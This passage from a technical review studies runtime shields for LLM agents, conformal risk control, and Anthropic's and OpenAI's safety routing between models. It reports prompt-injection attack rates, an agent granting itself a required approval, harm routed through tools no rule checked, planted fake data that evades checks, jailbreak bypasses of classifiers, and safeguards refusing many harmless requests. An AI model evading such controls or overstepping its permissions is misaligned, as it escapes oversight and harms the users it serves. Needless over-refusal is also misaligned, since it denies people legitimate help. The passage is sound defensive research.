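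A shield's rules largely determine whether it helps or hinders ordinary work. In customer-service tests with three leading models, each task included following company policy. FORGE raised the average success rate on airline tasks from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent, because blocking a violation gave the agent a chance to correct itself.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in tool results, the baseline agent already had the user's request repeated to it after each batch of results. Adding FORGE's rules about the source of data reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, but also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. Under a stricter policy, which forbids important actions once untrusted text has entered the agent's context, the agent completed only 33.2 per cent of harmless tasks.

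The medical-evacuation study also tested a small language model, with 12 episodes per condition. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction, the model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 episodes without the shield and in none with it. The shield refused an average of 2.4 calls per attacked episode and 4.6 per harmless one, even though harmless episodes rarely led to a violation. The model could plan around a refusal, so a refused call didn't necessarily mean a failed task. Twelve episodes per condition are too few to establish the size of these differences.

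In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found a possible reason for such drawbacks when they applied five general rules to recorded runs from existing tests. Each rule required approval before a risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8 per cent of the attacks in STAC, a collection of attacks that unfold over several calls. They also flagged 29.3 per cent of AgentDojo's harmless runs.

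In AgentDojo, the agent receives one message at the start and cannot ask the user anything later, so the records contain no approvals. A rule that allows payments only after approval therefore flags every payment. Neither collection records real times, which rules out conditions such as "approved within the last 24 hours". Kekatos and colleagues only replayed recordings, so the 29.3 per cent measures how often a shield would have intervened, not how many tasks would have failed.

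A more specific rule for the banking tasks flagged a payment only if the recipient had not appeared in the account data. This reduced false alarms from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless runs, but also reduced detection from 79 to 70 per cent of successful attacks. An attacker could evade 94 per cent of the alarms by planting a line that looked like account data. Requiring the recipient to appear in the result of a lookup the agent had made closed this gap without changing either rate.

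Most of these designs add little computing time or expense. FORGE typically decides in less than a millisecond, and MENTOR's most expensive labeler cost between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents per task. Progent was the exception in Anand and colleagues' tests. With it, Llama took about 31 seconds per call on the operations tasks, compared with 0.6 seconds without a shield.

### Compliance with the formal rules

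MENTOR is guaranteed to block every call that breaks the formal rules, provided that the labels are correct. The calls it allows are sure to comply with the manual only if the manual was also translated correctly into those rules, and Anand and colleagues say their loop doesn't prove that it was.

If the translator turns "an urgent reason and no economy seat" into "an urgent reason or no economy seat", the shield lets the agent book business class without an urgent reason when economy is full. The company then pays for a seat its manual forbids, even though the game, the solver and the labels all work correctly. The evaluator would reveal the mistake only if it wrote a sample covering this case and marked it correctly. Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for the translation loop, so the same misunderstanding could affect both the rules and the samples.

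A mistranslated rule can also prevent correct behaviour. If the rule bans flights over 500 kilometres instead of those under 500, the shield blocks the right booking and recommends a train. With masking, the agent couldn't write the correct call even if it understood the manual perfectly.

The choice of translator made a large difference. Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64 per cent of the operations tasks with rules from Claude Opus 5 and 68 per cent with rules from GPT-5.5, but on only 34 per cent with rules from Claude Sonnet or Qwen3.8.

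Bad labels did even more damage. On the patient-care tasks, Qwen3 succeeded three times out of three on 80 per cent of tasks when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, but on only 2 to 7 per cent when any of five open models not trained for labeling did. A small open model trained on GPT-4.1's labels raised this to 68 per cent. Without a shield, Qwen3 had succeeded five times out of five on 33 per cent of tasks, so a shield with bad labels was worse than none.

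Engineers can check a translation in other ways. Palumbo and colleagues check that every requirement has a formal rule and every rule has a basis in the text. Sistla and colleagues write their policies in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and can prove that a policy meets a separately stated aim, such as allowing no network access after the agent reads a secret file. This check catches mistakes in the detailed rules if the aim is correct.

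### Harm through permitted calls

Even a perfect translation of the manual permits any action its writers forgot to forbid. Under the three travel rules, an agent could book the same economy flight to Chicago five times, because each booking follows a distance check, covers more than 500 kilometres and uses the permitted class. If the tickets are non-refundable, the shield can't reverse the mistake, because it checks calls but has no recovery routine.

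An agent can also cause the harm a rule is meant to prevent by using a tool that nobody connected to the rule's check. In the evacuation study, one rule stopped the agent from sending patient records to unauthorised computers. The researchers later found three other tools, including one for copying records, that could put a record on such a computer without triggering the rule. They added the check to all three and wrote a test that tries to put a record on an unauthorised computer using every tool that can store one.

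The agent could also grant itself the approval that another rule required. The researchers fixed this by recording who issued each approval and accepting only those from someone other than the agent.

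## Routing requests between language models by measured risk

A shield checks the tool calls of whichever model is running, while a router decides beforehand which model should handle a request. Most routers choose by predicted quality and price without certifying anything. Companies also route for safety. Anthropic, for example, passes risky requests to a model that is less able to help with serious harm, but this doesn't show that the second model handles them well. A few methods have a proven limit on errors, but the limit applies to the average over requests like those in the calibration data.

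### How routers and cascades choose a model

A typical router estimates the probability *p* that each available model would answer a request correctly. It then picks the model with the highest value of

(1 − *w*) · *p* − *w* · *c*,

where *c* is the model's cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and *w* is the weight given to saving money. Suppose a large model has *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 1, and a small one has *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.1. With *w* at 0.05, the large model wins by 0.805 to 0.755. With *w* at 0.2, the small one wins by 0.62 to 0.52.

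A cascade sends each request to the cheap model first and passes it on only if the answer looks unreliable. This gives it more evidence than a router, because it can examine an answer before deciding, but hard requests incur the cost of both models. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) cites two early systems, a cascade called FrugalGPT (2023) and a router called RouteLLM (2024), which learns from people's preferences between answers.

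Later designs have brought little improvement. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. On average, the five most accurate methods on each benchmark were within 0.22 percentage points of one another. One of the top methods simply finds similar past requests and picks the model that did best on them. Even the best set-ups scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one.

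No real router could match the oracle, and more than half of the gap came from hard requests, which only a few of the models could answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are good overall, rather than which model will get a particular request right. Ten times as much training data, larger networks for reading the requests and further fine-tuning together added only 1.24 points on average. The researchers suggest showing the router part of each model's answer, which would make it more like a cascade.

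Two other papers report similar results. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested ten routing methods with 33 models and found that several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best routers are only a few points more accurate than the best single model.

These routers have no certified region, because an estimate of 0.9 has no proven limit on its error. Such estimates are also least reliable on the requests where the choice of model matters most.

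### Safety routing in Claude and ChatGPT

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model could seriously help attackers in cybersecurity and biology. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for misuse, therefore passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, and the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describe how this works for cybersecurity:

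1. A small program reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity.
2. A classifier examines the flagged conversations and decides, together with the first program's verdict, whether to block them.
3. If it blocks a request, Anthropic's apps run the request again on Opus 4.8 and tell the user about the switch.
4. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

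This is a latched monitor, and the user decides when to switch back. Switching back may trigger the classifier again, because the original request is still part of the conversation. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. The fallback may also block the request, and the newer Opus 5 and 5.5 pass some requests to a less capable model in turn.

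At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and acknowledged that they sometimes caught harmless requests. Outside testers, whose results *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects, found higher rates on their own questions:

| Where the rate comes from | Share of requests passed on or refused |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary use | under 5% of sessions |
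| Artificial Analysis, mixed tasks | about 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for agents | about 35% |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

These rates count every flagged request, so they don't show how many flags were mistakes. Results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, give a better idea. Fable 5 scored 93 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 56 per cent when Vals AI counted them as failures, so Opus 4.8 correctly answered more than a third of all the questions.

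According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. In August it retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related switches to another model by about 85 per cent in its tests. Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5. For cybersecurity, ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* reports 60 per cent fewer false alarms with Fable 5.1.

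OpenAI routes sensitive conversations in the opposite direction. In 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would pass conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work out its answer. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that the company had begun testing this routing for sensitive and emotional topics. The system switches models for one message at a time, so the monitor is unlatched. The Decoder notes that users learn of the switch only if they ask the model.

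OpenAI has also used less capable models as fallbacks. According to a forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's checks for suspicious cybersecurity activity moved some users to another model before the company had added notices. For some requests to GPT-5.6, OpenAI lets users wait for extra checks or retry with a faster model that may be less capable.

### What a weaker fallback can justify

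A Simplex fallback is certified for the current state, whereas Anthropic's argument for using Opus 4.8 as a fallback is based on capability. In tests of Fable 5.1, the classifiers consistently triggered on cybersecurity tasks, so the system performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help with such tasks than Opus 4.8 would.

This is a reasonable argument for limiting one kind of harm, but it depends on the classifier recognising the request and assumes that the help Opus 4.8 can give is acceptable. It doesn't show that Opus 4.8 responds correctly. A hospital technician who asks how to contain an attack on the hospital's network may get worse advice because of the switch, and the argument leaves out that harm.

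The weaker model can also behave worse in other ways. Anthropic audited Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks on in about 720 simulated investigations and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures. When a less aligned model took over, it acted less aligned, but it was also less able to help with serious harm.

Switching models in the middle of a task raises the handover problem from earlier sections. If the classifier triggers when the online shop's agent has redirected only the website, the weaker model takes over two databases that are diverging, and its limited hacking ability is no evidence that it can repair them. In Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6 per cent on those where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8 per cent of the whole exam on its own. The tasks with a handover were different from those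 without one, so the figures don't isolate its effect.

OpenAI's reason for its choice is closer to a claim that the model will handle the request well. OpenAI says that in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. This still compares averages, and OpenAI doesn't state a limit on how often the reasoning model fails a person in distress.

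### Conformal risk control as a rule for deferral

Conformal risk control uses past cases to choose a threshold that keeps the expected loss on the next case within a limit α. It extends conformal prediction from simple errors to any loss with a known maximum. Engineers also use conformal prediction to set safety margins for physical systems.

Overman and Bayati use it to decide when a "Primary" model may answer alone and when a more careful "Guardian", which can be a model or a person, should decide. Their method works as follows:

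1. Collect *n* past requests, each with a fixed list of possible answers, and record the score that each model gives to every answer.
2. For a trial margin *m*, keep every answer that the Primary scores within *m* of its favourite.
3. Calculate the loss for each request, which is the Guardian's score for its own favourite minus its score for the best answer that remains. The loss is zero if the Guardian's favourite is still on the list.
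4. Choose the smallest *m* for which (total loss + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.
5. For a new request, let the Primary answer if only its favourite is within *m*. Otherwise, let the Guardian choose from the remaining answers.

For example, if the Primary scores four answers 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it answers alone when *m* is 0.2. When *m* is 0.4, the Guardian chooses between the first two. The 1 added in step 4 assumes the new request has the largest possible loss. With 400 past requests and a budget of 0.10, the total loss can be at most 39.1.

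The experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The Primary was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and the Guardian was the full GPT-4.1. The loss was 1 if the Guardian alone would have answered correctly but the list no longer contained the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. The budget therefore limits how many percentage points of accuracy the system may lose compared with the Guardian alone. Each of 30 random splits used 400 questions to set the margin and the other 284 to test it.

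| System | Accuracy | Requests sent to the Guardian | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 55.9% | 0% | $0.03 |
| Budget of 25 points | 62.1% | 27.7% | $0.19 |
| Budget of 10 points | 76.6% | 62.1% | $0.41 |
| Budget of 5 points | 80.6% | 78.9% | $0.52 |
| Guardian alone | 83.3% | 100% | $0.62 |

The average loss of accuracy stayed within the budget each time. With a budget of 10 points, for instance, the average loss was 6.7 points, and the method was 3.1 points more accurate than a router that chose at random and cost the same. With a budget of 25 points, it was 1.1 points less accurate than random choice, so keeping to the loss budget doesn't guarantee a good use of money.

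The guarantee is relative to the Guardian's performance. GPT-4.1, the Guardian, was wrong on about 17 per cent of the questions, so a budget of 10 percentage points permits errors on about 27 per cent. If the Guardian for dangerous requests were a weaker model, the method would limit how far the system departs from that model's choices, even if those choices were bad.

In a second test, the two models chose between a more helpful reply and a safer one, and the average loss again stayed within every budget. But the Guardian was a rule that used people's severity ratings of the replies, so it could always identify the safer one. A deployed Guardian would have to do this without the ratings. Both tests also limited the models to a short list of answers, and Overman and Bayati note that free text would need a specially designed loss.

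### A guarantee for each calibration

Conformal risk control limits the average risk over all possible calibration sets, so one unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too loose. Learn then Test, a related framework, guards against this by testing, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that its risk is too high, and correcting for the number of tests (*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, 2026).

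*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses this approach for a cascade of models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. Each judge decides only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise a stronger judge takes over, and if none is confident enough, the cascade makes no decision.

The calibration starts with a very strict confidence threshold and lowers it step by step. Each step calculates an upper limit on the judge's rate of disagreement with people, and the process stops before that limit exceeds the target. For example, if the target is at most 10 per cent disagreement, with 90 per cent confidence, and the judge meets the threshold in 100 calibration cases, it may disagree with people in at most 5 of them. With 6 disagreements, the true rate could plausibly be above 10 per cent.

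In one experiment, Jung and colleagues used a cascade of three judges, from Mistral-7B up to GPT-4 Turbo, to compare summaries, with a target of 90 per cent agreement with people. They calibrated the cascade on 500 cases and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. The cascade met the target in 90.8 per cent of the splits, close to the guaranteed rate of 90 per cent. A simpler method, which treated GPT-4 Turbo's raw error rate as its true error rate, met the target in only 47.5 per cent.

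The cascade decided only 55.7 per cent of the cases, so a person would have to judge the rest. It also judges finished texts, so a wrong verdict can be corrected later. An agent's mistake may be irreversible. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) is one example of continuing work on such guarantees.

### How many tests a certificate takes

The same statistics show how many tests it takes to certify a model for one type of request. If a model fails on 1 per cent of requests, its chance of passing 299 independent tests is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. Engineers who see no failures in 299 tests can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To allow one failure, they have to plan for 473 tests. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

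Certifying 20 types of request takes more than 20 times the work of certifying one. If each certificate has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 64 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, engineers can allow each certificate a 0.25 per cent chance of error. Each type must then pass 597 tests without a failure, which makes 11,940 tests in all.

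A router could keep a list of models, as the juggling robot does with policies, and pick the first one certified for the type of request. If none were certified, the request would go to a person. With three models and 20 types of request, there are 60 possible certificates. Each needs 706 tests, for a total of 42,360. Running that many is a lot of work but feasible if a program can grade the answers, though it may not be if experts have to grade them.

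A failure rate of 1 per cent per step is far too high for an agent. If a task has 50 steps that fail independently, at least one step fails in about 39 per cent of tasks. To keep the failure rate for the whole task below 1 per cent by certifying the steps, engineers would have to show that each step fails at most 0.02 per cent of the time, which takes about 15,000 tests per type of step. Testing 299 complete tasks gives the same assurance for the whole task, provided that future tasks resemble the tested ones.

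### Changing users, attackers and correlated errors

All these calculations assume that future requests come from the same source as the tests. Suppose 5 per cent of requests are hard, and a model fails on 10 per cent of those and 0.5 per cent of the easy ones. Its overall failure rate is just under 1 per cent. If new users raise the share of hard requests to 30 per cent, the same model's failure rate rises to about 3.4 per cent.

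Separate certificates for hard and easy requests would remain valid when the mix changes, as long as the router identifies each type correctly and the requests within a type stay similar. That is the main reason to certify 20 types separately instead of one average. Jung and colleagues tested a mild change by calibrating their judges on texts from some models and evaluating them on texts from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90 per cent of the runs. Only the source of the texts changed, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of requests.

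The models and classifiers change too. Between June and September 2026, Anthropic retrained its classifiers for Fable 5, replaced the fallback for biology and released Fable 5.1. Each change would require new tests of the combined system.

Attackers break the assumption completely, because they look for requests on which the system fails. If every attempt to get past a classifier has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 299 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and can then reuse the attempt that worked. A failure rate that is excellent for ordinary users may therefore offer little protection against a determined attacker.

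For this reason, Anthropic also relies on people and programs that search for failures. Before launch, an external programme tested for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which is a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrower bypass that outside researchers reported within days of the launch. Less capable models could produce the same results, so the capability argument largely held in that case. A new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but it also flagged more harmless programming requests.

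Telling users about a switch also helps attackers, because they can use the notices to test what gets through. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic at first concealed its restrictions on requests about developing advanced language models, which it expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The company then apologised and made the restrictions visible. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it explained that visible safeguards have to withstand probing, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. It warned that the change might increase false alarms for a time.

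Errors within a task are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands its instructions at the start may get every later step wrong. With an average failure rate of 1 per cent per step, 39 per cent of 50-step tasks would have at least one failure if the steps were independent. The share can be as low as 1 per cent if all the failures are in the same tasks, or as high as 50 per cent if each failure is in a different task.

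Correlation also weakens the tests. If 299 tested steps come from only 30 tasks, they may provide no more evidence than 30 independent tests. Thirty tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5 per cent.

The solution is to count whole tasks. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) does this for a model that solves problems and decides whether to submit its answers. It treats each family of related problems as one unit, so errors within a family can be correlated without affecting the guarantee. With 300 families and a target of 6.5 per cent, at most 18 wrong answers may pass the threshold in calibration, which limits the expected rate of wrong submissions to 19/301, or about 6.3 per cent. The families still have to be exchangeable, so that a new one is no more likely to be hard than those in the calibration set. For agents, evidence takes more work to collect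 this way, because a task with 50 steps counts as a single test.
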